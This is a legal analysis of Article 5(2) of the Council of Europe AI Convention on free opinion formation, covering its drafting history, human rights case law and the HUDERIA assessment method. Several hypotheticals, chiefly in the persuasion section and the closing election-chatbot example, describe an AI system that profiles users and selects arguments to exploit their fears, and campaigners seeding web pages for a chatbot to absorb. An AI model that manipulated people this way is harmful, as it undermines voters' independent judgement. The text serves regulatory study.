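# Article 5(2) of the Council of Europe AI Convention: protecting the free formation of opinions

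## What Article 5(2) says and how the official commentary explains it

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is a treaty on how states should govern AI so that its use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 5(2) requires each state that joins to try to protect its democratic processes where AI is involved, including people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The paragraph is a single sentence, and much of its meaning depends on an official commentary and on older human rights law.

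### The Convention and its status

The Council of Europe is a Strasbourg-based organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 and the court that applies it. According to its overview of the AI Convention, a temporary committee began examining in 2019 whether an AI treaty was feasible. A successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), drafted and negotiated the text from 2022. Eleven states from outside the organisation took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

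A state is bound by ratifying the convention, not by signing it. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026. Fifteen are Council of Europe member states, five are other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and one is the European Union. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a monthly list of treaty actions. As of 27 November, that month's list showed no further ratifications.

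The Convention is therefore not yet in force, and Article 5(2) does not yet bind anyone. The Convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states. Three are still missing, and at least two of those must come from member states. No EU country has signed in its own name, so the most likely candidates are the other 14 member states on the list, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. After the last required ratification there is a three-month waiting period, and the Convention takes effect on the first day of the following month. If the three missing ratifications all came in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027 at the earliest.

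Alongside the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) published an Explanatory Report that comments on each article. According to its opening lines, the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty but may help readers understand the provisions. It is good evidence of what the negotiators had in mind, but it cannot settle a dispute about what they agreed.

### The operative words

Article 5(2) requires every Party to "adopt or maintain measures that seek to protect its democratic processes" at every stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement (Council of Europe, 2024). These processes include "individuals' fair access to and participation in public debate" and "their ability to freely form opinions". A Party is a state, or the European Union, that is bound by the Convention.

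Article 5(2) requires governments to "adopt or maintain" measures, so they can introduce new ones or rely on those they already have. The Explanatory Report says that either course may be equally sufficient, and that "measures" can include legislation, industry agreements, court rulings, circulars and guidance without legal force. A country with a working electoral code, an independent media regulator and a data protection law might ratify the Convention and change nothing, provided that it had first assessed the risks and found those arrangements adequate.

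"Seek to protect" is weaker than the wording in several neighbouring articles. Articles 4, 8 and 9 call for measures "to ensure", for example, that AI activities are consistent with human rights obligations or that someone is accountable for harm. Both paragraphs of Article 5 use "seek to" instead. The equally authentic French text uses *visent à protéger*, "aim to protect". In their comments on Article 4, the drafters described states' existing human rights duties as obligations of result, meaning that a state must achieve the outcome but may choose how. They made no such remark about Article 5. The natural reading is that a Party is responsible for the aim of its measures, and presumably for their seriousness, but not for the outcome. If a network of automated accounts swung a referendum despite a reasonable monitoring programme, the state would probably not have breached Article 5(2).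 The text gives no test for when a measure is too weak to count as seeking to protect.

Because Article 5(2) refers to "its democratic processes", a Party must protect its own elections and debates. Nothing in this wording requires it to protect a neighbour's voters from a system that someone operates on its territory, although Article 25 separately commits the Parties to co-operate and exchange information about risks. The drafters acknowledged that "democratic processes" has no commonly agreed definition, and pointed to basic features that all democratic countries share. Their examples extend well beyond elections and include political pluralism, many forms of civil and political participation, and respect for political minorities.

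Article 5(2) covers activities throughout the lifecycle of an AI system. The Explanatory Report divides these into eight kinds, from planning and design through data collection, testing and deployment to retirement. Article 2 also defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes a chatbot that writes about politics and a system that ranks posts in a social media feed. A Party could therefore address how engineers design the ranking as well as the false stories that spread through the feed.

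"Fair access to and participation in public debate" covers both entering the debate and taking part in it. "Fair" is a looser standard than the "full, equal and effective participation" in political and other affairs that the preamble refers to. It need not mean that every speaker gets the same audience, but a moderation system that silently removes posts in a minority language because its developers never tested it on that language would be hard to call fair. The commentary gives no measure of fairness. It places the phrase under political pluralism, alongside freedom of expression, independent media and a range of parties.

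Article 5(2) ends by referring to people's "ability to freely form opinions", whereas older human rights texts usually protect a *right* to *hold* opinions. An ability is a fact about people and their circumstances, and Article 5(2) gives individuals no new claim to it. "Form" refers to the stage before a person has an opinion. The French version, *se forger librement une opinion*, roughly "to forge an opinion for oneself freely", makes it even clearer that people form the opinion themselves. The sentence lists this ability as part of "democratic processes", which suggests that the paragraph concerns opinions that bear on public life, and that a system which manipulates people into buying a product falls instead under Article 7, on human dignity and individual autonomy.

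### How paragraph 1 differs

Article 5(1) requires the Parties to take measures that seek to keep AI systems from being "used to undermine" the integrity, independence or effectiveness of democratic institutions and processes. Its examples are the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. The drafters described it as mainly institutional, while Article 5(2) "principally" covers democratic processes. For example, paragraph 1 covers an AI tool that lets a ministry steer the drafting of court judgments, and paragraph 2 covers a chatbot that gives millions of voters slanted answers about a ballot question.

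Paragraphs 1 and 2 overlap, since paragraph 1 also mentions processes, but they differ more sharply in how the harm comes about. The phrase "used to undermine" in paragraph 1 suggests that somebody is doing the undermining, perhaps on purpose. Paragraph 2 doesn't require this. Its wording is broad enough to cover a case where people may lose some of their ability to form opinions because a company, with no political aim, tuned its feed to hold their attention.

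### How much a Party has to do

Under Article 1(2), measures throughout the Convention must be "graduated and differentiated as may be necessary", depending on the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Explanatory Report, a Party first assesses the risks in a given context, taking account of imbalances of power and wider effects on society. It then considers which measures would address those risks and decides whether its existing rules are enough or need updating. The drafters wanted Parties to consider uses including targeted advertising and algorithmic content selection.

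Article 5(2) therefore calls for very little for a town's chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection, and much more for a system that writes a different political message for each voter in the last week of a campaign. Each Party balances the competing interests itself, so two governments could in good faith reach different answers about the same system.

Severity is hard to assess when the impact is on people's opinions. A slight influence on one reader is trivial for that reader, but the same influence across an electorate may decide a close vote. Because Article 1(2) counts impacts on democracy as well as on human rights, a Party can add these small effects together. The article does not specify how large the total must be before a stronger measure becomes necessary.

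### Paragraphs 42 to 48 of the commentary

The commentary on Article 5 begins with the potential benefits of AI. AI could help citizens understand politics better, draw more of them into debate and improve the integrity of online information. It could also bring representatives closer to the people they represent, which could affect campaigns and policymaking. These benefits matter for interpretation because a Party that kept AI out of politics would give up gains the drafters valued.

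Paragraphs 43 and 44 describe the threats. The drafters feared that AI could fragment the public sphere and weaken civic participation and trust. They mentioned disinformation and misinformation, whether AI generates the content or manipulates authentic material, as well as prejudiced decisions about individuals, influence on court rulings, and unlawful surveillance that discourages people from speaking or assembling. Two other concerns relate directly to Article 5(2): AI could shut out people who already have little voice, and it could "exacerbate manipulative content curation". The latter is the closest the commentary comes to discussing the everyday selection of what people see, and the drafters did not develop it. Paragraphs 45 and 46 advise considering the risks carefully before using AI in these settings, and list the democratic features on which Parties "may wish to focus".

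In paragraph 47, the drafters wrote that democracy rests on the assumptions that individuals have agency, the "capacity to form an opinion and act on it", and influence, the "capacity to affect decisions made on their behalf". AI can strengthen or undermine both, and the drafters gave this as their reason for including the ability to form opinions freely. They attributed the two assumptions to Article 7, although neither "agency" nor "influence" appears in that article.

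The pairing of agency and influence explains why a treaty on democracy should address how people form opinions. A voter can have full influence, with an honest count and a responsive parliament, and still lack agency because someone else has engineered the opinion behind the vote. Conversely, a citizen who thinks independently has agency but lacks influence if no institution heeds them.

Paragraph 47 also gives two examples of what measures "could" include: general cybersecurity against malicious foreign interference in elections, and steps against the spread of misinformation and disinformation. The drafters tied both to "public sector uses of artificial intelligence", which is odd because both mainly defend against what outsiders do. Cybersecurity keeps intruders out of voter rolls and party email accounts, which protects opinion formation only indirectly. Steps against disinformation are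 more directly relevant, but they address falsehoods. Neither example covers a chatbot that misleads or manipulates people with true statements, for instance by selecting and timing them to exploit a weakness.

Paragraph 48 states that Article 5 is not meant to "create, reduce, extend or otherwise modify" existing standards on any human right, including freedom of expression, association and assembly, and gives political advertising as an example. Paragraph 13 adds that no provision of the Convention is intended to create new human rights. The meaning of "freely" in Article 5(2) therefore has to come from existing law. A government that wants to restrict political deepfakes cannot cite the provision to restrict more speech than human rights law already allows, and a citizen cannot cite it as the source of a new right against manipulation.

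### What existing law protects

The two treaties that matter most here are both on the Explanatory Report's list of instruments that may bind the negotiating states. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) is a United Nations treaty with members on every continent. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the Council of Europe's member states, but not AI Convention signatories such as Japan or the United States.

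Article 19(1) of the Covenant gives everyone "the right to hold opinions without interference". Article 19(2) protects freedom of expression, and Article 19(3) allows states to restrict expression by law where necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting national security or the reputations of others. It does not allow them to restrict opinions. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, confirmed in its General Comment 34 (2011) that the right to hold opinions has no exceptions. The Committee said that this right includes the freedom to change one's mind for any freely chosen reason, and that any effort to coerce people into holding or giving up an opinion is prohibited. General comments do not bind states as a treaty does, but courts and governments give them considerable weight.

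The Committee had already applied the right in the case of Yong-Joo Kang, a South Korean prisoner, in 2003. The prison authorities ran an "ideology conversion system", which offered better treatment and a better chance of parole to inmates who renounced their political views. The Committee found a violation, even though Kang could refuse if he gave up these benefits. The case therefore shows that interference does not require physical force.

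General Comment 25 (1996), on the right to vote and take part in public affairs, comes closest to the language of Article 5(2). In it, the Committee wrote that voters should be able to "form opinions independently", free of violence, threats, compulsion, inducement and "manipulative interference of any kind". The older law therefore covers the forming of opinions here, and it treats manipulation as a wrong separate from force and bribery. However, the Committee did not define manipulation, and it was writing about voters, while public debate also goes on between elections. In the same passage, it accepted reasonable limits on campaign spending where one side's disproportionate spending would distort the voters' choice. The volume of messages can thus justify regulation even when each message is lawful by itself, which is relevant to systems that produce messages at almost no cost.

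In the European Convention, Article 9 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and lets states limit only the manifestation of religion or belief. Article 10 includes the "freedom to hold opinions" in freedom of expression and protects it from interference "by public authority". On its face, the limitation clause in Article 10 applies to all the freedoms in the article, so its wording protects opinions less strongly than the Covenant's does.

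### Persuasion and interference

The same treaties also protect people who try to change others' minds. Freedom of expression includes the freedom to impart ideas of all kinds, and the European Court of Human Rights has held since *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976) that this covers ideas that offend, shock or disturb. An argument that persuades a voter to switch sides does not interfere with the voter's freedom of opinion, however skilful it is.

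The European Court's limit on persuasion is clearest in its religious cases. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993) it ruled for a Jehovah's Witness whom Greek courts had convicted after he visited a neighbour to discuss religion. It distinguished bearing witness to one's faith from improper proselytism, which could involve offering material or social advantages, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, or even violence and brainwashing. Five years later, in *Larissis v. Greece*, it considered air force officers who had tried to convert both subordinates and civilians. The Court accepted the penalties for approaching the subordinates, who could not easily leave a conversation with a superior, but rejected those for approaching the civilians. It decided both cases on the means of persuasion and the relationship between the people involved, not on how far anyone's beliefs had changed.

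That approach settles the easy cases for AI. A chatbot that openly argues for a candidate is persuading, while a government system that threatens to cut people's benefits because of their views is interfering. One harder case is a system that infers from a user's messages that she is lonely and anxious about money, then picks the political argument most likely to work on someone in that state. The system makes no threat and offers no bribe, and canvassers have always adjusted their pitch to the person at the door. But the user may not know that the argument was chosen for her, and the system may have far more information about her than a canvasser could.

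In its 2019 declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes, the Committee of Ministers called for public debate on where to draw the line between permissible persuasion and unacceptable manipulation. It suggested that manipulation might be subliminal or might exploit vulnerabilities and cognitive biases. The Explanatory Report lists the declaration among the texts that the negotiators took into account, but Article 5(2), adopted in 2024, does not draw that line.

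The line is harder to draw because the right is absolute. A court can weigh the reasons for and against a restriction on expression, but a practice that counts as interference with opinion under Article 19(1) of the Covenant is forbidden whatever the reasons for it. Courts have good reason to apply that category sparingly, because too broad a definition would outlaw ordinary campaigning. Subtle influence is therefore likely to fall under the law of expression, where the speaker also has rights and the state must justify each restriction.

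## How the wording changed during the negotiations, 2022 to 2024

For most of the negotiations, the clause that became Article 5(2) would have required states to protect people from manipulation. The word "manipulation" was still in the December 2023 draft, in brackets, but was gone by March 2024. The published records of the talks contain no explanation for its removal.

### From the 2019 declaration to the first drafts

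The idea predates the treaty negotiations. In the Council of Europe's *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities* (2019), the member governments warned of a growing threat to people's right "to form opinions and take decisions independently of automated systems". The ministers were worried about personalised persuasion that works below the level of awareness, though they conceded that its effects "remain underexplored". They encouraged states to provide effective legal guarantees against it. For elections, they wanted voters to have comparable levels of information from across the political spectrum and to know about "political redlining", in which a campaign addresses only the people it is most likely to sway.

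The first attempt to turn the declaration's concern into binding treaty language was the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a proposal of 30 June 2022 by the chair of the CAI, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider. Article 15 listed aims for measures on AI systems that pose significant risks. Point (b) was to preserve people's freedom, dignity and autonomy, particularly their ability to make "informed decisions free from undue influence, manipulation or detrimental effects" that harm free expression, democratic participation or other rights. Point (c) was to give everyone "equal and fair access to public debate", taking account of the public and private entities that help shape that debate.

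Other articles in the draft relied on the list of aims in Article 15. Article 12 required states to make the developers and users of a high-risk system reduce its risks, guided by those aims. Article 13 used the same aims to identify unacceptable risks and required states to have the power to respond with a moratorium or ban as a last resort. In principle, a state could have used this power to ban a system that manipulated voters. The adopted Convention only requires a Party to assess whether a ban is needed.

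In the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, the two points became Articles 9 and 10. The duties no longer depended on a finding of significant risk, and each Party had to take "the necessary measures". It was enough that an influence "may" harm people's rights. The preamble lost a list of harms that had included information distortion, unlawful electoral interference and the weakening of human agency. GPD's *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023), a commentary by the human rights group Global Partners Digital, cited the new Article 9 among the draft's strengths.

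### The July 2023 draft and the CDDG's comments

Schneider and the secretariat merged the two articles in the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July. Article 6(1) now protected the "ability of anyone to reach informed decisions free from undue influence or manipulation". For the first time in these drafts, it also mentioned the freedom to hold opinions without interference, the right in Article 19(1) of the Covenant. But that freedom came at the end of a list describing the context, and the article still protected decision-making. The draft also dropped the reference to private entities. An asterisk marks the article as a proposal that the Committee had not yet discussed, so its wording is weak evidence of what states were willing to accept.

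The European Committee on Democracy and Governance (CDDG), another Council of Europe body, responded on 19 September with its *Comments of the CDDG on the consolidated working draft* (2023). It argued that democracy and the rule of law are connected but different, and asked for a separate article on each. Its model article on democracy would have protected "the freedom of anyone to hold opinions without interference (or manipulation)" through AI. Another paragraph applied the same formula to participation and to "equal and fair access to public debate". This would have made opinions central to the clause rather than background, and tied them to an existing right. The round brackets suggest that the CDDG considered the mention of manipulation optional.

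The CAI did not create the separate article. The report of the October session, the Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting* (2023), records only that delegations discussed the question.

The CDDG had more success with the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report. Paragraph 47 repeats, almost word for word, a passage on agency and influence from the CDDG's comments. The report changed "citizens" to "individuals", which includes residents who cannot vote, and described two assumptions as "important" rather than "cornerstone". The list of democratic features in paragraph 46 also closely follows one that the CDDG took from the Reykjavík Principles for Democracy, which European leaders adopted in May 2023. The CDDG had made its point about agency while discussing the treaty's scope, under Article 4 of the July draft. The passage's move from there to paragraph 47 may explain its odd reference to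 Article 7.

### Brackets in December, new wording in March

At the October session, delegations had also discussed the "proxy rights" in Article 6, which apparently meant the named freedoms of assembly, expression and opinion. The options were to extend the list, or to remove it and explain the matter in the Explanatory Report. By December the whole list was gone, including the freedom to hold opinions. The commentary on Article 5 mentions the other named freedoms but not that one.

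The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (18 December 2023) came out of the Committee's second reading, so it reflects negotiation between states more directly than the chair's texts do. Article 5(2) now required measures that "seek to protect" participation in democratic processes and fair access to public debate. A third item, the ability to reach decisions free from influence or manipulation, was in square brackets, which in treaty drafts mark wording not yet agreed.

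The bracketed text also offered a choice between "undue" influence and "harmful and malicious external" influence. A foreign intelligence service running fake accounts would meet either description. A domestic party that used a chatbot to exploit its own supporters' fears might exert undue influence, but hardly external influence, and a company that only wanted its users' attention would not be malicious.

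In January 2024, delegations suggested that Article 5 might need to cover media freedom, the protection of journalists and their sources, fair elections, and open and informed public debate, according to the Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024). None of these were added to the article. Schneider had asked delegations at the start not to reopen settled wording and to look for compromises on the rest.

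The draft that the Council of Europe published on 20 March 2024 has the final wording of Article 5(2), except for a missing plural. The phrase "ability to freely form opinions" replaces the bracketed phrase.

| Draft | Article | What states had to protect | Named wrong | Strength of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 15(b) and (c) | Informed decisions; equal and fair access to public debate | Undue influence, manipulation, detrimental effects | Measures "aimed at" these goals, for systems posing significant risk |
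| January 2023 | 9 and 10 | Informed decisions; equal and fair access to public debate | Undue influence, manipulation, detrimental effects | "Necessary measures" |
| July 2023 | 6(1) | Informed decisions, in the context of equal and fair access and of freedoms that include holding opinions | Undue influence or manipulation | "Necessary measures" |
| December 2023 | 5(2) | Participation and fair access; in brackets, decisions | In brackets: influence (undue, or harmful, malicious and external) or manipulation | Measures that "seek to protect" |
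| March 2024 | 5(2) | The state's democratic processes, including fair access to and participation in debate and the ability to form opinions freely | None | Measures that "seek to protect" |

### What the changes amount to

The wording of the duty became firmer in 2023 and then softer again in the adopted text. The 2022 text referred to measures "aimed at" certain goals, which is close to the adopted "seek to". The 2023 wording, "necessary measures", would have let critics argue that a particular measure was necessary and that the state had failed to take it.

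States argued about the retreat from that wording. At the December 2023 session, according to the Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting* (2023), delegations discussed whether measures that "seek to ensure" were sufficient, or whether the treaty needed obligations of result. In January they returned to the choice between "seek to ensure" and "ensure", particularly in Article 5 and the article on accountability. The December draft of the accountability article had the words "that seek" in brackets. By March the negotiators had removed them, leaving a duty to adopt or maintain measures "to ensure" accountability, but they kept "seek to" in Article 5. Since they used the stronger wording a few articles later, the weaker wording in Article 5 is unlikely to be loose drafting.

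The change from "decisions" to "opinions" moves protection to an earlier stage. A false message giving the wrong polling date may still lead a voter who has already formed an opinion to decide badly. That harm now fits more naturally under participation, or democratic processes more generally, than under the wording on opinions. The word "informed" had already been dropped, between July and December. Without it, the clause gives a government no mandate to judge whether its citizens know enough, which is probably a gain for free expression. But it also gives citizens less support when they complain that an AI system, without lying to them, left them ignorant of something important.

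The earlier drafts referred to manipulation and undue influence, so a critic could point to a practice and argue that it was manipulative. Article 5(2) dropped those terms and refers to people's ability to form opinions. A critic now has to argue that a practice impairs that ability, which is harder to observe than the practice itself.

The word "equal" before "access" also disappeared between July and December, although the CDDG had kept it in its proposal. Equal access would have encouraged comparisons between speakers, such as whether a ranking system gives a small party's posts the same chance of being seen as a large party's. "Fair" access is a looser standard that does not require such parity.

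The last change was to who and what the provision protects. The July draft referred to "anyone". The March text protected the state's own democratic processes, including the individual's ability to form opinions freely. The early drafts had also treated manipulation as an injury to personal autonomy, whether or not politics was involved. Autonomy and dignity moved to a separate article, now Article 7. The concern about manipulation survived in the commentary on that article, where the drafters wrote that a reference to autonomy was particularly appropriate because AI systems have a capacity for "imitation and manipulation".

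### The duty on AI-generated content

Another bracketed proposal, Article 7(2) of the December 2023 draft, began with the words "In view of Article 5" and required measures to enable the "detection and transparency" of AI-generated content. These measures would have supported Article 5, the democracy article, in practice, for instance by helping voters to recognise a synthetic recording of a candidate.

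By March the negotiators had removed the separate paragraph. Article 8 now requires measures to ensure adequate transparency and oversight, "including with regards to the identification of content generated by artificial intelligence systems". The duty is no longer linked to Article 5, so it covers fake product reviews as well as fake speeches. The new wording uses the stronger verb "ensure", but what counts as adequate depends on the context and the risk. The Explanatory Report mentions labels and watermarks (recognisable signatures embedded in a system's output), subject to the availability and proven effectiveness of the technology.

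Identifying synthetic material helps people who would otherwise mistake it for authentic material. It helps much less when people know they are talking to a chatbot and are manipulated anyway, and it does nothing against a feed that selects only human-made posts.

### What the meeting records explain

None of the Committee's reports from its third plenary in January 2023 to its tenth in March 2024 explains why manipulation was removed from the clause or names the delegation that proposed removing it. They are short official summaries that list topics without attributing positions. The Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024) says of the text only that the Committee examined, discussed and approved it. It also notes that the European network of national human rights institutions voiced concerns about the draft and how the Committee had examined it.

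Written reasons for the change may well exist. The drafting took place in a group open only to potential Parties, and civil society organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, protested at their exclusion. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that Schneider responded by promising everyone in the plenary a rationale for proposed changes within days of each drafting session. A month later, after leaks that included the positions of particular delegations, the secretariat raised the classification of the documents from "restricted" to "confidential". Schneider said in the Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting* (2023) that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public. The decisive change was made during the revisions of the December draft. The Council of Europe's *Agenda* (2024) for the March session lists the third of these revisions,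 also marked confidential.

### When drafts can be used to interpret a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Article 32 also allows the use of "supplementary means", including the treaty's preparatory work and the circumstances of its conclusion. An interpreter can use these to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but can use them to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. The International Court of Justice treats both articles as customary law, so they also apply to states that never ratified the Vienna Convention, such as the United States.

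Drafts are preparatory work, but they do not all deserve the same weight. The chair's proposals of 2022 and July 2023 show what was under discussion, and the brackets in the December draft show where states still disagreed. A state that joins the Convention later could also fairly object to an argument based on papers it was never allowed to see.

The word "freely" is open enough for Article 32 to matter. A Party might, for example, do nothing about a company's chatbot that secretly profiles voters and uses true but carefully chosen statements to play on their fears. Its government might argue that this is outside Article 5(2), because the negotiators removed the word "manipulation" after it had been in the draft for a year and a half. It could add that they dealt with manipulation under Article 7.

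The argument has some force, but it would exclude too much from the clause. The negotiators removed the whole phrase, including "undue influence". If every deleted term fell outside the clause, "freely" would protect people against little more than open coercion. The commentary on Article 5 also warns of "manipulative content curation", which would be strange if the article had nothing to do with manipulation. States drop bracketed words for many reasons. They may find them too vague, too narrow or unnecessary, and without a recorded reason we cannot tell why they dropped these.

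The European Court of Human Rights faced a stronger version of the government's argument in *Young, James and Webster v. United Kingdom* (1981). British Rail had dismissed three men for refusing to join a trade union. The drafters of the European Convention had left out a rule against compelling anyone to join an association, and the preparatory papers did explain that this was because some countries had closed shops. The Court was willing to assume that the omission was deliberate, but still held that compulsion was not completely outside freedom of association. It found a violation because the pressure on the men had been so severe.

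The opposite argument is that the broader wording includes manipulation. In ordinary language, a person does not form an opinion freely if someone covertly exploits her weaknesses to produce it, and the UN Human Rights Committee had already named manipulative interference in its comment on voters. This reading is more convincing, but the drafting history limits it. The general wording does not restore the whole of the deleted phrase, as if the states had accepted a specific duty to keep people free from every undue influence. The government in the example could not dismiss the chatbot as irrelevant to Article 5(2), but it could assess the risk and conclude that its existing laws were enough.

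Once the Convention is in force, its Parties will be able to answer the question more directly. They will meet under Article 23 as a Conference of the Parties, which can make specific recommendations on how to interpret the text.

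## How HUDERIA would assess harm to opinion formation

Under the Convention, a Party assesses the risks of a chatbot or news feed before deciding what to do about it. The Council of Europe has published a voluntary method, HUDERIA, that public authorities and companies can use to judge how an AI system might harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It prompts assessors to consider manipulation and how people form opinions, but leaves them to decide how much weight to give their findings.

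### From treaty appendix to voluntary guidance

HUDERIA is older than the treaty negotiations. The CAI's predecessor asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to design an assessment method. The resulting proposal, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), was long and included questionnaires, templates and a formula for scoring risk.

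The CAI's secretariat at first wanted the method to be part of the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022), dated 17 May, placed it in an appendix, which states could revise more easily. The chair's draft treaty of June 2022 relied on that plan. An opening set of questions would have exempted systems unlikely to pose significant risks from further assessment. For all other systems, questions about their technology and their effects on rights would have been obligatory.

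The CAI adopted HUDERIA on 28 November 2024, six months after the Convention. According to the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), HUDERIA is not mandatory, has no legal effect and is not intended as an aid to interpreting the Convention. A citizen therefore cannot rely on it to establish what "freely" means in Article 5(2). A Party may adapt HUDERIA, use parts of it or choose another method, provided that the Party meets the Convention's requirements on risk management.

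HUDERIA begins with a context-based risk analysis, COBRA, which was the first part to receive detailed supporting material. The CAI adopted this material in November 2025 as five "resources": lists of risk factors (A, B and C), areas of concern (E) and sectors (F). It considered a Resource D but left it out. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a combined edition published in April, says the Committee of Ministers approved the resources on 25 February, but the decision, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), records only that the ministers' deputies "took note of" them. The preface to the resources says they are neither minimum standards nor examples of best practice.

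Much of the rest is still unwritten. A new committee, the CDNET, took over the work in 2026, and the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) assigned it five further components. Guidance on risk analysis and stakeholder engagement is due by the end of 2026, as are recommendations on roles and responsibilities. Procurement guidelines, a report on compatibility with other frameworks, and templates are due a year later. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), in April 2026 the committee sent the stakeholder guidance back for revision, aimed to have the recommendations on roles ready for its next plenary in October, and postponed the templates. None of the five components was finished when the secretariat issued that report in June.

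### The four elements and the four variables

HUDERIA has four elements, and assessors may reorder them or use only some. In one of them, the Context-Based Risk Analysis (COBRA), they describe the system and the people it may affect, look for risk factors and map the possible harms. They then decide how much further assessment the system needs. They can stop there if its likely impact is insignificant. A system that is incompatible with human rights or democracy should not go ahead. Assessors also consider "zero questions", such as whether an existing tool would do the job with less risk.

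The second element is stakeholder engagement, in which assessors identify the people affected, reflect on the limits of their own perspective and choose a way to consult. They then examine the harms in detail in the risk and impact assessment. The last element is a mitigation plan, with this order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier situation, and finally compensate them. Assessors repeat the process when the system or its surroundings change.

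Assessors judge each possible harm by four variables:

- Scale is the seriousness of the harm.
- Scope covers the number of people affected, their vulnerability and how long the impact lasts.
- Reversibility is how far it is possible to return people to the situation they were in before.
- Probability is how likely the harm is.

The first three together make up severity.

For human rights, the guidance suggests considering both grave effects on a few people and slight effects on many. For democracy and the rule of law, it points to wide scope and lasting effects on people, institutions and society. The drafters did not explain the difference, but there is a good reason for it. A prison that tortures one inmate has fully violated that inmate's rights, however well it treats the others. In an election, the harm depends on the combined influence on all the voters, and the result binds everyone,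 including people who never used the system, until the next election.

Assessors also consider cumulative effects, including those of similar systems operating at the same time. This would matter if several election chatbots ran on the same model and shared its slant.

### The prompts that bear on opinions

Prompt C.1.2 concerns systems designed for "individual-targeted curation, profiling, prediction or behavioural steering". Its explanation is about transparency, although the wording suggests a concern with manipulation. The risk it describes is that people may not know what data the system uses, why it produced an answer, what the steering is for or who receives their profile. Prompt C.6.1 covers malfunction, misuse and malicious use, and mentions that spreading misinformation and disinformation at scale could affect individual autonomy and therefore democracy. A chatbot that disclosed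 its profiling and worked exactly as intended would raise few concerns under either prompt, even if it swayed its users' opinions.

Resource E, the list of 17 areas of concern, goes further in Area 6, which covers thought, conscience, religion and belief. Resource E acknowledges that the content of freedom of thought is disputed, but suggests that it could include protection from "impermissible alteration of thought". It does not explain when an alteration becomes impermissible. Most of Area 6 concerns religion, and its warning about AI that subtly shapes people's perceptions refers to religious or spiritual convictions.

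Political opinions fit better under area 7, on opinions, expression and information. This area includes the ability to form and share ideas freely "without covert manipulation or constraint", and mentions censorship, biased content selection and reduced access to the full range of viewpoints.

Area 16, on democracy, is the closest to Article 5(2). It uses much of the same language about fair access to public debate and the free formation of opinions, and adds free and fair elections. It lists three ways AI could harm them: deception or false information, manipulation, and intimidation or behavioural control. The negotiators had dropped the word "manipulation" from Article 5(2) by March 2024, but it reappeared twenty months later in this non-binding guidance.

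Resource F matches sectors with these areas. Under democratic processes, the entry on the electoral system includes the distribution of electoral information. The entry on media covers pluralism, automated news, content moderation and free expression during elections, and another covers public discourse and consultations. Resource F matches all three with the areas on expression and democracy. However, it doesn't match any of the 16 entries for essential private-sector services with democracy, not even communication services or information technology. The list is only illustrative, but a company that checked only those 16 entries could assess an election chatbot without considering its effect on the election.

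### A chatbot before an election

Suppose a company launches a free chatbot eight weeks before a national election and expects two million of the country's four million voters to use it. The chatbot answers questions about parties and policies, remembers earlier conversations and adapts its answers to each user. The company has not instructed it to favour anyone.

The company's assessors begin by recording the chatbot's purpose, its data and the people it may affect, including voters who never open it, small parties that rarely appear in its training data, and speakers of minority languages. Under prompts A.3.1 to A.3.3, they record that the reach is national, the number of people affected is large, and the effects could last a full parliamentary term. C.1.2 applies because the chatbot tailors its answers. Under C.6.1, the assessors consider whether campaigners might fill the web with pages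 written for the chatbot to pick up.

The assessors find three main harms. The chatbot could give people the wrong polling date, select true facts that favour one party, or use what it remembers about a person to choose the arguments most likely to persuade them. Testing can catch the first, which is a factual error. The other two are harder to detect and most directly affect how people form opinions.

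A zero question is whether the electoral commission's website or a simple questionnaire comparing party positions would serve voters as well as the chatbot. Either would be easier to check, but neither could answer follow-up questions from someone who finds party manifestos hard to read. The assessors decide that the chatbot has real benefits and needs a full assessment.

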